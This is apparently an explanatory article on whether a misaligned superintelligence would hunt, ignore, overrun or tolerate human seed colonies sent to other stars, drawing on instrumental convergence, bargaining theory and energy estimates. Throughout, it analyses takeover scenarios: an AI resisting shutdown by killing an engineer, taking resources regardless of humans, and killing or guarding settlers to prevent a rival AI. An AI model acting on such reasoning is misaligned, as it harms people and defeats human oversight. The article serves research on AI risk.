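# Whether a misaligned superintelligence would pursue, ignore or tolerate human seeds that escape into space

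## The question and the ideas it rests on

Some people who worry that advanced AI could destroy or permanently disempower humanity have wondered whether part of humanity might escape first. They usually imagine a seed, a small craft sent to another star with everything needed to start a new human population. It could carry living people, embryos, genetic data or uploaded minds (human minds running as software), along with machines that build a settlement from local material. Suppose people launch such craft, and then a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humanity) that does not share human aims takes power on and around Earth. It could hunt the seeds down, leave them alone, destroy them without meaning to, or knowingly let them live.

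### Where the question comes from

The best-known version concerns escape to Mars rather than to other stars. In 2012 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, toured the SpaceX rocket factory and talked over lunch with Elon Musk, who runs the company. *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times article by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), reports that Musk said he planned to colonize Mars to escape overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow and destroy humanity on Mars too. Musk had not considered that danger, and he soon invested in DeepMind to stay close to its work.

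Musk's biographer, Isaacson (2023), tells the story a little differently in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*. In his version, Musk wants a refuge from world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilization, and Hassabis tells him to add AI to the list. There is no mention of machines following people to Mars. This matters because Mars would be a decent refuge from an AI that stayed on Earth, just as it is from an asteroid, which hits only one planet. Musk does not seem to have given up on the idea. Isaacson describes him in March 2023 still speculating about the time left to build a Mars colony before an AI apocalypse.

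People who work on AI risk have mostly been less hopeful. One online debate compared the usefulness of an off-Earth colony with that of a warm scarf. The colony's main defender, who knew that almost everyone else disagreed, argued that a settlement of carefully chosen people, free of old institutions, might do better at building a safe AI. But the defender took it as obvious that living off Earth would give essentially no protection from a hostile AI. Another participant thought that colonies would improve institutions over the long run, and added that being more useful than a scarf is a low standard. The debate was mostly about whether colonies would help people do better work, and hardly touched on using them to hide.

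Another forum proposal, labelled "Escape", is to send human biological information towards the cosmic event horizon at or near the speed of light. Once it was far enough away, the accelerating expansion of the universe would put it beyond the reach of anything that left Earth later. People on Earth could never recover it either. The proposer offered this as a last resort, assuming only that a superintelligence cannot break the laws of physics, and conceded that the engineering might take longer than building the superintelligence.

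*Plan E for AI Doom*, a forum post about what would still be worth doing if extinction were certain, rejects both hiding seeds on the Moon and launching "a thousand postcards" towards Alpha Centauri, arguing that the AI would sweep the Solar System and reach anything people can reach, only faster. It instead favors powerful broadcasts, which nobody can call back, in the hope that another civilization will receive them and learn what humans were and valued. But the argument about the Solar System doesn't directly extend to Alpha Centauri, because overtaking a craft that left years ago is a different task from clearing out one's own planetary system, and an AI that could do it might still not find it worthwhile.

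The examples above are a fair sample of the direct literature, which is thin. It consists of a reported lunch and some forum threads, most of which decide in a sentence or two whether the AI would come after anyone. There seems to be no sustained analysis of what a superintelligence would do about seeds already on their way. Nearly all the relevant arguments were made about other cases. Some concern humans still on Earth, who live on top of resources the AI could use and within reach of its hardware. Others concern rival space-faring civilizations, which have industry and territory of their own. A seed is far away, as those civilizations are, but for a long time it is weaker than either they or the humans on Earth.

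### What a seed might carry, and how it might leave

Proposals for interstellar craft tend to rely heavily on onboard AI. The basic reason, according to Hein and Baxter's *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018), is that a craft light-years from home cannot wait for instructions and must largely run itself. *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization* (2016) describes missions in which AI probes build colonies before any people arrive, and others in which an artificial general intelligence raises humans at the destination from individual cells, which avoids having to transport adults. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning behind opposing views of AI risk, includes the more modest idea that AI-led missions could place human knowledge and DNA in space as a time capsule. Such a capsule would be less than a seed because it would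 depend on someone else to open it.

The lighter the human cargo, the more the machines have to do. A ship full of adults could in principle manage with fairly simple automation, but a canister of frozen cells needs machines that can raise children and run an industry for decades without help. The seeds that are cheapest to launch may therefore carry the most capable AI. A superintelligence would have most reason to worry about these seeds, because the settlers could use what they brought to build a second superintelligence.

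The launch date also matters. A seed that leaves well before the takeover (the point at which the AI holds effectively all power on and around Earth) has a head start, meaning the time between its own launch and the launch of whatever the AI sends after it. A seed that leaves during the takeover has almost no head start, and its builders may be relying on computers that the AI already controls. A faster seed takes longer to catch, but launching it takes more energy, which makes the launch harder to hide. Secrecy protects a seed from pursuit, since an AI cannot chase a craft it does not know about, but it also rules out the AI deliberately sparing the seed.

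### Four outcomes

In the remark the Times reports, Hassabis does not explain why the machines would follow people to Mars. They might go to pursue the people or for the planet itself. The people die in both cases, but different facts would change the result in each.

Pursuit is deliberate action to destroy or capture seeds because they are seeds. Overrunning is taking the matter and energy that a seed depends on, with no aim of harming it. If the AI encloses a star in solar collectors, a settlement that depends on the star's light dies, even if the AI never considered the settlement. The AI-risk writer Yudkowsky (2024) makes this point about Earth in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, replying to people who expect a superintelligence to leave humanity alone because the Solar System is so large. Letting sunlight through to Earth would mean giving up a minute share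 of the Sun's output, but Yudkowsky argues that an AI with no interest in Earth has no reason to give up even that. The argument applies to a distant settlement only once the AI's machines reach its star, because until then the settlement does not obstruct anything the AI is doing.

Ignoring means that the AI takes no action about seeds because no action is worth the resources. **A seed that is ignored may still not survive.** The AI may decide that a seed is not worth chasing and still arrive at the same star a thousand years later because it wants the star itself. Even if the AI never comes, the seed may fail, since nobody has yet run an interstellar voyage or raised a population from stored cells. Conversely, people could survive a pursuit that came too late.

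Toleration is knowingly letting seeds live, for a reason, even though the AI gives up something it could use. The reason could be slight concern for humans, or the expectation that somebody will give the AI something in return for their safety. It could also be curiosity, which is roughly what Musk hopes for. Isaacson reports his view that an AI built to seek truth would probably want to preserve humanity as an interesting part of the universe. From on board a seed, toleration and ignoring would look identical for a long time. The difference would show when the AI had a use for the star, because it would leave sunlight for a settlement only if it was tolerating it.

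### Why a chess-playing robot would want the stars

Definitions of misalignment vary, but in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) finds a common element: goals or behaviour that are unintended or undesirable from a human point of view. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would meet this loose standard. The question about seeds concerns a much stronger case, a superintelligence whose aims conflict with human survival and flourishing or simply leave them out, which does not require it to hate people.

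In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, which is something an agent values for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. An AI could be superb at all of these while caring only about calculating digits of pi. The thesis concerns what is possible, and by itself does not establish how likely a real system is to have any particular goal.

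A second idea, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals tend to seek the same means, which makes such an AI partly predictable. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2007) called these shared tendencies drives and said they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. His example is a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) sets out this example at length.

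A robot whose only goal is to win at chess has a reason to prevent people from unplugging it, because it can't win games while unplugged. If it expects a particular engineer to keep trying, it has a reason to kill that engineer, and nothing in its goal counts against murder. More computing power would make it better at chess, so it has a reason to acquire computers, and then the energy and matter to make more of them. Most of that energy and matter is in space. Getting there early gives the robot longer to use the resources, and arriving first in a region keeps others from using the resources there. Spreading copies of itself across many places protects it against losing any one of them.

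Bostrom applies the same reasoning to expansion into space, where the seeds would go. A superintelligence without serious rivals would have reason to build replicating probes, machines that travel to another star and make copies of themselves from what they find there. Because the probes replicate, one successful launch would be enough to acquire a large part of the observable universe. The machinery would spread outwards from Earth in a sphere, at some fraction of the speed of light, until cosmic expansion carried the remaining regions out of reach. Modest goals would not obviously prevent this. A robot whose only goals concerned games played on Earth could still use distant matter to plan its play better or to build defences around the board.

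In a footnote, Bostrom observes that human beings might be threats to a misaligned superintelligence and are certainly physical resources. Either would give it a reason to eliminate people on Earth, but only the threat would give it a reason to pursue seeds. A seed craft contains a negligible amount of matter, and the resource worth having is the star it is heading for. A superintelligence seeking resources would therefore overrun the seed as it expanded to take that star.

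Thorstad separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that agents will actually seek it. A third, far stronger version of instrumental convergence holds that they will seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help with many of Thorstad's aims, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it, because other things matter too. Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments fail to establish the strongest claim. Much of this objection no longer applies if we assume the AI has already taken over, since it has then already sought power to that extent. Some of the objection remains, because an AI could seize a planet for one goal and also have weaker goals that give it reason not to kill the last humans alive.

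In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Tarsney (2025) models an agent moving through a tree of choices and chance events, with its final goals drawn at random because we don't know them. He finds some truth in the thesis that power is useful for most goals, but also proves that power cannot rank every pair of options. In many situations, no notion of power predicts what the agent will choose unless we know its final goals. The thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which describes an AI around the time of a takeover rather well. But chasing a seed means spending resources now to remove a danger that may never appear, and it is not clear which choice leaves the AI more powerful. Instrumental convergence is therefore decent evidence that the AI would expand, but much weaker evidence that it would pursue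 escaped seeds.

### When pursuit pays

Whether it would hunt comes down to a comparison. Pursuit pays if

chance the seed becomes a rival × loss it would cause > cost of pursuit + whatever is gained by sparing it

The chance is the probability that the seed, left alone, grows into a power able to take or destroy something the AI would otherwise have had. It covers the whole future, so a seed that is helpless on arrival can still have a chance above zero. The loss is how much worse off that rival would leave the AI, judged by the AI's own goals. For the chess robot, it is the number of games it never wins because the rival controls the stars or has attacked it.

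One reason against pursuit is that it uses energy, matter and machines that the AI could have put to other work, and may delay its other plans. If the AI already means to send probes to the same star, only the extra resources count, such as those needed to send them sooner or faster. Another reason is whatever the AI would gain by sparing the seed. It might weakly prefer that humans exist, or it might benefit from how others respond. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* suggests that an AI which cooperates with its creators might expect better treatment from other civilizations. A robot that values only chess would gain nothing of the first kind, and would value the second only so far as it led to more chess.

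The formula makes two simplifying assumptions. The first is that the AI multiplies values by probabilities and picks the option with the best total. Tarsney, whose model assumes the same, calls this a substantive assumption. The second is that a chase would succeed. If the pursuers might fail, the left side should count only the part of the danger that they would remove.

The comparison also covers only pursuit. If the AI holds back because pursuit would take too many resources, it is merely ignoring the seed and may overrun it later. If it holds back because of what it gains by sparing the seed, it is tolerating it, and the settlers are safe as long as that gain exceeds what their star is worth to the AI.

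## The case that it would hunt them down

The case for pursuit is that people who had built one superintelligence could presumably build another, and the AI that took over would have reason to prevent this. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, makes this argument about people on Earth. He assumes an AI that is completely indifferent to humans, and first argues that it would overrun them by using the Sun and the biosphere as fuel. He then argues that humans alone might stand no chance against a superintelligence, but the next one they built could in principle be a problem. The AI could make everything it owns robust against a new superintelligence, or monitor people closely enough to stop them even if they tried to evade the monitoring. Soares thinks killing them would be easier than either.

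A seed holds almost no matter worth taking, so the AI's reason to pursue it would be the danger it poses. A few hundred settlers could never fight their way back to the Solar System, but if they switched on a superintelligence of their own, their small numbers would hardly matter.

### The argument at a distance of light-years

Soares was writing about people the AI could reach immediately. For a settlement around another star, the argument depends on five premises, and distance makes some of them more plausible and others less.

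1. The settlers carry, or could work out again, what it takes to build a superintelligence. Distance makes this less likely. Earth has billions of people and a great many chip factories, while a seed has a small crew or none, and has to dig its first mine.
2. They would have time to finish. Distance makes this more likely, because decades or centuries may pass before anything from Earth could interfere.
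3. What they built could cost the AI something it values. On balance distance weakens this, since the AI would have spent the same centuries growing, and the newcomer would start with a single planetary system. It would at least start out of reach of a quick strike.
4. The AI could not make itself safe by watching the settlers or by trusting them. Distance makes watching much harder. From 20 light-years away, the AI sees the settlement as it was 20 years ago. A probe sent at half the speed of light takes another 40 years to get there, and finds a settlement 60 years older than the one the AI saw.
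5. Removing the settlers would cost less than the danger they pose. Distance weakens this considerably. On Earth the AI could kill people more or less in the course of taking their resources, but a seed requires a special journey, with all the energy that a pursuing probe needs.

If all five are true, and the AI gains nothing by sparing the settlers, then it should attack.

The settlers' abilities depend a good deal on their cargo. A seed of frozen embryos has to carry capable machines, so it may be only a few steps from building a superintelligence, and it would not need a large population to take them. A ship of farmers with simple tools would be more like the isolated people of North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean. In the comments on *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a forum post on whether space colonies would protect humanity from extinction, one participant asks why an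 AI would bother to kill the Sentinelese. The participant suggests that it might want all available resources, but that would again be overrunning people rather than hunting them. Soares's argument about a second superintelligence doesn't apply to people who can't build computers, so it supports hunting only some seeds. An AI that could not tell from afar what a craft was carrying would have to judge it by the average danger of such craft or inspect it up close.

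### Why a promise of restraint would not help

The settlers could offer never to build another superintelligence if the AI leaves them alone. Both sides might prefer this to a chase, but the AI would have little reason to accept.

Political scientists have studied this difficulty in war. Fighting destroys things that both sides want, so there should nearly always be some bargain that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that one reason states sometimes miss it is that they cannot always bind themselves to keep the bargain, which he calls a commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can promise to make only modest demands later, but once it is strong it will be able to get more, and no higher power will hold it to its word. Its neighbour can foresee this and may prefer a preventive attack, which means striking the rising state while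 it is still weak.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) sets this out in a simple model, which can be applied to a seed with some invented numbers. Suppose the AI and the settlement are dividing up the resources of a region of space, year after year. If the AI attacks now, it is certain to win, but the fight permanently destroys 5% of the resources, so it keeps 95%. If it waits, the settlement grows until it would have a 10% chance of winning a war. A war would still destroy 5%, so the settlement could expect to get 10% of the remaining 95% by fighting, and can demand that much (9.5%) in return for peace. That leaves the AI with 90.5%, less than the 95% it would have kept by attacking at the start.

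Both sides would be happier with a treaty that gave the settlement 2% for ever. The AI would keep 98% and the settlers would live. But when the settlement is strong enough to get 9.5%, nothing will hold it to 2%, and the AI knows this in advance. In Powell's model, an AI that cares about the future almost as much as the present attacks when

increase in the settlement's chance of winning × (1 − share destroyed) > share destroyed

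When the share destroyed is tiny, the comparison is between the settlement's chance of winning and the share of the AI's resources needed to deal with it. If dealing with a seed used up a billionth of what the AI owned, a rise of slightly more than one in a billion in the settlement's chance of winning would justify it. Nobody knows either number to within many powers of ten, so we cannot tell from the model whether the AI would attack. The model does show that a seed is not safe merely because it will be weak for a long time.

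The settlers' good intentions would not solve the problem either. In Fearon's account, a declining power can have reason to attack a rising one even when both understand each other's motives perfectly and neither is especially greedy. It need not fear an invasion, only the peace it will have to accept once its rival is strong. Fearon's example is Russia before the First World War. To avoid a preventive attack, Russian leaders might have liked to promise Austria and Germany that they would not push too hard in the Balkans. But a stronger Russia would have been tempted to push harder whatever its leaders had wanted earlier, so the promise was not worth proposing.

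A seed's promise would be worse in one respect, since the people who made it, and who might have kept it, would be dead long before it was tested. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that human honour is an accident of evolution and not a feature of all minds. The piece is about promises that AIs make to people, but here the promise comes from people, who do sometimes keep their word at great sacrifice. To rely on the promise, the AI would still have to expect that honour to last through every later generation and carry over into whatever machines the settlers built.

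Fearon's model allows for ways to avoid a preventive war. A rising state can give away or limit the sources of its new strength. In classical European diplomacy, for example, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains. A seed could similarly leave behind everything its builders knew about AI. Its safety would then depend on whether the AI at home could verify this, and on whether the settlers could survive without intelligent machines. The AI would also have less reason to attack early if it could commit to fighting later rather than giving in to a stronger settlement, because the settlement would then gain less by growing. States find such commitments hard to make. A superintelligence might manage it by building weapons that it could not call off, though the settlers would have to know about the weapons and believe the threat.

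Powell finds that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power is large and rapid compared with what the two sides save by not fighting. If the shift is slow, the weaker side can make enough concessions as it grows to keep the stronger side from attacking. A colony of farmers would grow slowly, but a colony that switched on a superintelligence might go from harmless to dangerous within a year, between two observations from Earth.

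*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein 2025) applies the same theory to AI. Goldstein expects sudden jumps in power because AI systems may gain abilities abruptly as developers scale them up, or may improve themselves. One of his historical cases is Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from building nuclear weapons. In his scenario, humans are the established power and the AI is the rising one. With seeds, the AI is the established power and the settlers are the rising one, but his reasons for expecting a jump still apply because the settlers' jump would come from an AI they built.

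Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs of roughly human-level power because models of bargaining don't apply when one side is far stronger, as when humans step on ant-hills. One reader of his forum summary, *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, commented that learning to negotiate with humans would be a small part of the ants' survival problem. A newly landed seed would be about as weak next to a superintelligence, so the theory of war applies to it only because of what it might become. If the settlement could never grow much, the theory gives little reason to attack it. Goldstein quotes the political scientist Jack Levy, who argues that the motive for preventive war is much weaker when the challenger has limited potential for growth.

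The historical record is mixed. Fearon quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But Fearon doubts that preventive logic produced the First World War without other causes, and notes Levy's view that it is rarely enough by itself to cause a war. States considering preventive war usually expect to suffer badly even if they win. An AI chasing a small craft would have much less to lose, so preventive logic is more dangerous for seeds than it has been for states.

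### How a latecomer could take whole galaxies

A settlement might need thousands of years to build anything that could threaten an AI with the resources of the whole Solar System. In *Capturing the cosmos*, the physicist Olson gives a reason why this delay might not reassure the AI. He imagines a race to fill the universe with replicating probes. If one group's probes travel at 50% of the speed of light and a competitor's at 51%, the competitor reaches the nearest large galaxy about 100,000 years earlier, which may be enough to take all of it. A head start of a decade or even a millennium hardly matters by comparison. Anyone who wants the cosmos therefore wants no one else to launch, even long after their own probes have left.

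Olson has small, secretive human groups on Earth in mind, and considers a runaway AI unlikely to be the one to launch. After a takeover, however, the AI could stop all launches from Earth, leaving a settled seed as the only place from which humans could launch a rival expansion. With Olson's speeds, a settlement that launched faster probes 10,000 years after the AI would still reach the nearest large galaxy some 90,000 years ahead of it. The AI would reach everything in the Milky Way first, because the settlement's probes would need about 250,000 light-years to make up the lost time. But an AI that valued distant galaxies as much as near ones would still care about losing the distant ones.

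This requires the latecomer to have faster probes. A superintelligence might send its own at close to the highest speed that physics and engineering allow, and then nobody could go much faster. It could also keep launching improved probes. The incentive Olson describes is strongest for an AI that launches early, with immature technology, and weakens as that technology approaches its limits.

Olson's argument also applies to AIs that have no use for the stars. Someone who wants the universe left empty, he points out, cannot rely on persuading every future generation, since a single launch would undo a thousand years of restraint. The reliable method is to send probes that settle everywhere and do nothing except stop others from gaining a foothold. An AI with strong views about who should not have the galaxies would be in the same position. Its probes would eventually reach any settled star,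 but they would only need to stop the settlers from launching, which they could do without killing anyone.

### Would the danger reach every planet?

Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, thinks distance does little to reduce the danger from AI. Spreading out protects people against disasters that strike different places independently. In a passage from *The Precipice* (2020) that *Space settlement and the time of perils* quotes and disputes, Ord writes that unaligned AI is "almost completely correlated" across planets, meaning that if it affects one, it will likely affect all. The only other danger he describes this way is vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the nature of empty space that would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached.

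Comparing an AI to a collapsing vacuum is a little misleading for seeds, because an AI can decide that a small settlement is not worth the trouble. An AI might also destroy every settlement by simply overrunning them, so the risks to different settlements could be almost completely correlated even if the AI never hunted anyone.

*Space settlement and the time of perils* objects that a misaligned AI can't spread by signal without a recipient, and that some settlers would leave Earth to get away from it and would refuse all contact. A commenter replies that the AI needs no recipient, because an automated killer probe is far easier to send than a human colony. The discussion was mostly about settlements within the Solar System, but this reply seems right for other stars too, since a probe with no passengers would avoid most of the difficulties a seed would face on the same trip. The AI could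 probably send a probe, then, but it would also need a reason to. The same commenter thinks it very unlikely that all misaligned AIs would want to hunt down tiny remnants of humanity, and the post's author thinks any that did would need "a strange set of motives". The commitment problem helps the case for pursuit because it supplies a fairly ordinary motive, one that states have acted on before.

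If people on Earth built a superintelligence they could not control, settlers on a distant planet with the same knowledge might well do so too. The settlers' AI would probably have different aims from the one on Earth. Even peaceful settlers could therefore create a rival to the first AI by mistake, and that risk would give it as good a reason to attack them as their ambitions would.

### Guards instead of killers

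These arguments treat killing the settlers and leaving them free as the main options. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about the long-term effects of AI, objected to this in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*. He wrote that an AI could keep several superintelligent police for every human. They would use little energy compared with human bodies, let alone with a trillionth of the AI's resources, and could also look after the humans' habitat and control the technology around them. The AI would not need to invent anything new, since it would already be using equally secure machines everywhere else. In the same discussion, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano similarly thought that even a moderately advanced civilization could keep the chance of serious trouble from humanity much lower than one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

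This reply is strong when applied to people on Earth. Soares worried that clever humans would subvert the monitoring, but their guards would be far cleverer than they are and would control every computer they could reach.

The AI would, however, have to get guards to a distant settlement. Shulman's estimate leaves out this step because people on Earth are already where the AI is. Delivery might take almost no effort for a seed that left during the takeover, if the AI already controlled the seed's computers and could hide a guard among them. It might also take little effort if the settlers kept listening to broadcasts from Earth and the AI could take over their machines by signal. Otherwise the AI would have to send a probe, and sending one to guard the settlers would take most of the effort of sending one to kill them.

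Guarding, then, combines pursuit with toleration. Sending machines to capture a settlement because it might become dangerous is pursuit, but keeping the settlers alive afterwards, when killing them would take slightly fewer resources, is toleration. The settlers might live well, but they would have lost the independence that made a seed worth launching. A guard that watched from a distance, and stepped in only if someone started to build a superintelligence or a fleet of probes, would be closer to plain toleration.

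Killing the settlers would probably take somewhat fewer resources than guarding them. A weapon can strike at full speed, while a guard has to slow down on arrival and then needs power and repairs for as long as the settlement lasts. Powell describes how a state may go to war for a similar reason, attacking a rival it could deter indefinitely because paying for deterrence every year costs more than getting rid of the rival once. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the endless expense of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or dictatorship, and that the country might have to consider starting a war at a time of its own choosing. It never started one, but a nuclear war would have harmed the United States far more than destroying a colony would harm the AI. If the AI plans to occupy the settlers' star anyway, guarding them would take almost nothing extra, because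 a few of the machines already there could keep watch.

The guards could still fail. *Reducing the probability that AI takeover involves violent conflict*, an online discussion, includes a warning that an AI that gave 0.1% of its concern to human welfare would not necessarily spend 0.1% of its resources on keeping humans alive. It would also need to be 99.9% confident that they posed no threat to everything else it cared about, and they might have computers it did not control, or know how to make new AIs. By the same reasoning, an unguarded settlement with a 1% chance of ruining all the AI's plans would be safe only if the AI gave it more than 1% of its concern. If guards could reduce that chance to the one in a billion that Christiano suggests, about a billionth of its concern would be enough, not counting the resources needed to send and maintain the guards. But Soares's argument is about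 an AI with no concern for humans at all, and if such an AI also expected no reward for mercy, it would have no reason to spend even those resources.

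## The case that it would ignore them

An AI that would not use any resources to guard settlers might not use any to kill them either. A few thousand people around another star have nothing it needs and could not harm it for centuries, so it might never bother to attack them.

### Who would bother with a remnant?

The fullest exchange on this was on the EA Forum in 2024, under Matthew Rendall's *Space settlement and the time of perils*. Rendall and a commenter called titotal disagreed about whether colonies would protect anyone, but neither expected most AIs to go looking for survivors. titotal suggested that Rendall's worry should be about "extinctionist" AI, not misaligned AI in general. Rendall pointed out that countries that hardly interact rarely fight, which is presumably why Bolivia and Bhutan do not go to war with each other. One theory of why South America has seen so few wars between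 states is that barriers such as the Amazon make fighting difficult and leave the countries with less to fight about. Light-years of empty space would be a much more effective barrier.

titotal's question about the people of North Sentinel Island turns this around. Anyone who expects the AI to kill even them must think it has a motive that reaches that far, and the same motive would probably reach a colony on Pluto, about ten years away by present-day spacecraft.

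The comparison fits a seed less well, because the islanders and the Pluto colonists live in a planetary system that the AI is going to use anyway, and the seed's settlers do not.

Some astrobiologists also expect AI to ignore living things, though they are writing about aliens. In *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, De Visscher (2020) imagines a civilization that sends out a self-replicating AI to make planets habitable. The AI develops its own aims, such as surviving and becoming more intelligent, and spreads far faster than its makers. De Visscher thinks that if it came across a biological intelligence unrelated to itself, it would probably see neither a threat nor a resource, and would ignore or study it.

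De Visscher calls this part of the paper speculative at best, and it transfers poorly to seeds, because the settlers would belong to a species that has already shown it can build a superintelligence, rather than being unrelated strangers. De Visscher also expects any two AIs that meet to merge, since each would gain from absorbing the other's intelligence. If that were right, a second superintelligence would be no danger to the first, and the main motive for pursuit would disappear. But a chess-playing AI would have to give up part of its goal to merge with an AI that had a different one, and it might prefer that the other AI was never built.

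### What a chase would take

The claim that seeds are not worth chasing is partly a claim about energy, which we can check. Suppose the AI launches a one-tonne probe at 87% of the speed of light. At that speed the Lorentz factor, the number by which motion multiplies an object's total energy, is 2. The energy of motion is then

(2 − 1) × 1,000 kg × (3 × 10⁸ m/s)² = 9 × 10¹⁹ joules

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules every second, so the launch would use roughly a quarter of a millionth of a second of its output. Humanity takes nearly two months to use that much energy. An AI still running on human power stations would probably have better uses for the energy, but the amount would be negligible to one that had surrounded the Sun with collectors. In its first years, the AI might therefore ignore a seed and then chase it later.

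A real chase would need more than this. Launchers waste energy, some probes would fail, and a probe that has to search or slow down must carry extra equipment. Suppose the AI sends a thousand probes and wastes 99% of the launch energy. It then uses 9 × 10²⁴ joules, or about a fortieth of a second of sunlight. (Whether the probes could find and catch the seed is a separate matter, and here we can assume that they would.)

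A fortieth of a second is almost nothing, but the danger from one small settlement is almost nothing too, so we need to compare the two in the same unit. Take a patient AI that expects to use the Sun for a billion years and values every year equally. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the seed becomes a rival in 5,000 years, and that the rival would deprive the AI of 1% of the sunlight it would otherwise have used. The expected loss is

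1/1,000,000 × 1/100 × 1 billion years = 10 years of sunlight

Chasing the seeds saves more than ten billion times the energy it uses. Even if the chance of a loss were only one in a trillion, the expected loss would be about five minutes of sunlight, far more than the fortieth of a second of sunlight needed for the chase.

An impatient AI, which values each year 1% less than the year before, would ignore the same seed. To this AI, the Sun's entire future output is worth only about 100 years of its present output. It also discounts a loss that begins in 5,000 years by a factor of about 7 × 10²¹. The expected loss is then less than 10⁻²⁰ seconds of sunlight, which is less energy than the chase would use. With the other numbers unchanged, this AI would chase the seed only if the danger would begin within about 700 years.

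These numbers are invented, but they show why we can't conclude that an AI would ignore the settlers just because the threat is negligible. If the AI is patient and can always use more energy, even an extremely small danger justifies a chase. It would hold back if the danger were zero, or if a chase would not reduce it. A chase might not reduce the danger if the AI's ordinary expansion was going to reach the star before the settlers could do anything dangerous.

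### Why indifference could still kill the settlers

An AI that never chased the settlers could still take their star. The usual answer is that space is big and the AI can find what it needs elsewhere. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) cites Tipler's assertion that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone, and presents a mathematical model for testing such claims.

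The model divides the universe into regions, each with its own state. At every step, the AI divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. Some actions use up resources, some produce more, and many are possible only if the AI already has enough. The model can easily include space travel, because the AI can't act in a distant region until it has gathered and used the resources needed to get there. The AI scores each region's final state, adds up the scores, and follows the plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if that region's score is the same whatever happens.

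Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a plan for a region that returns everything the AI puts in and, at some point, yields something extra. Building solar panels is an example, since they take energy to make but later produce more than that. Their first theorem is that if a region the AI is indifferent to offers a cheap lunch, and the AI can start on it with resources its best plan leaves idle, then some equally good plan takes resources from that region. The second adds that if the proceeds would also let the AI do better elsewhere than it could without any resources from the region, every best plan takes resources from it. The third extends this to an AI that cares a little about the region. It will still take the resources if it gains more elsewhere than the most it could lose there.

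They illustrate this with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of cells marked 0, 1 or X, and the AI wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a 0 or a 1 for a unit of energy, leaving a useless X, and spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. If the AI is indifferent to a region and there are enough 0s elsewhere to convert, every optimal plan burns all of that region's cells or all but one. If it does care about the region, it turns many of the cells into 1s and burns the rest. In both cases it destroys whatever pattern of 0s and 1s the inhabitants might have preferred.

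The model gives the AI no reason to pursue a seed in flight, since catching the craft would probably take more energy than its matter could supply. Taking a settled star, however, would require very little energy compared with what the star would provide. Once the AI had enclosed a star like the Sun, it would recover the launch energy of a one-tonne probe in a quarter of a millionth of a second. Slowing the probe down and building the collectors would take more energy, but the star would still supply far more than the AI had used.

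The model simplifies by putting resources from every region into a common pool, which the AI can use anywhere at the next step. In practice, energy collected 20 light-years away would be hard to send home. An AI that values chess games wherever they take place could still use that energy on the spot to run more games. But an AI that cares only about events in the Solar System might have almost no use for a distant star, and the conditions of the second theorem could then fail.

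The model also can't represent pursuit. Regions affect one another only through the AI's resources, so a settlement can't grow and attack its neighbours. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that they can include other agents only by assuming that the AI can somehow predict the results of its actions. They also assume that the AI finds the best plan, which a real system might not do.

They conclude that anyone who expects an AI to leave people alone has to show that the resources around those people are not worth collecting. Pointing to richer places is not enough, because the AI can take those as well. They find it hard to believe that Earth's resources would not be worth collecting, since each square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in living things. The claim is more plausible for a distant star, at least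 for a while, because the journey takes years and the AI would probably go to closer stars first. Once its machines are nearby, the settlers are in much the same position as people on Earth.

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* compares sunlight to money. Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and his being rich is no reason to expect him to send anyone $77 unless he wants to. Even if he gave his fortune away at random in $77 gifts, he would run out after about two billion of them, and there are far more than two billion things he could spend it on. Settlers on an Earth-like planet around a Sun-like star would need about the same fraction of that star's light. If the AI owned a million other stars, leaving them that light would take a smaller share of its wealth, but an AI with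 no interest in the settlers would have no more reason to do it.

The same reasoning also counts against the idea that the AI would ignore escaping seeds. If it would not give away $77, it should spend a cent to prevent an expected loss of $77.

### AIs that would leave seeds alone

An AI would ignore a seed permanently only if it gained nothing from killing the settlers or from taking their star. Several kinds of goal come close to meeting this condition.

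The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligence with a short-term goal. It wants only to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible, so it has no reason to hoard resources or improve its own mind, since both would delay the milk. An AI like that would not take over the world. The impatient AI from the earlier calculation might do so, because it would benefit quickly, but it would then have little interest in what settlers might do thousands of years later.

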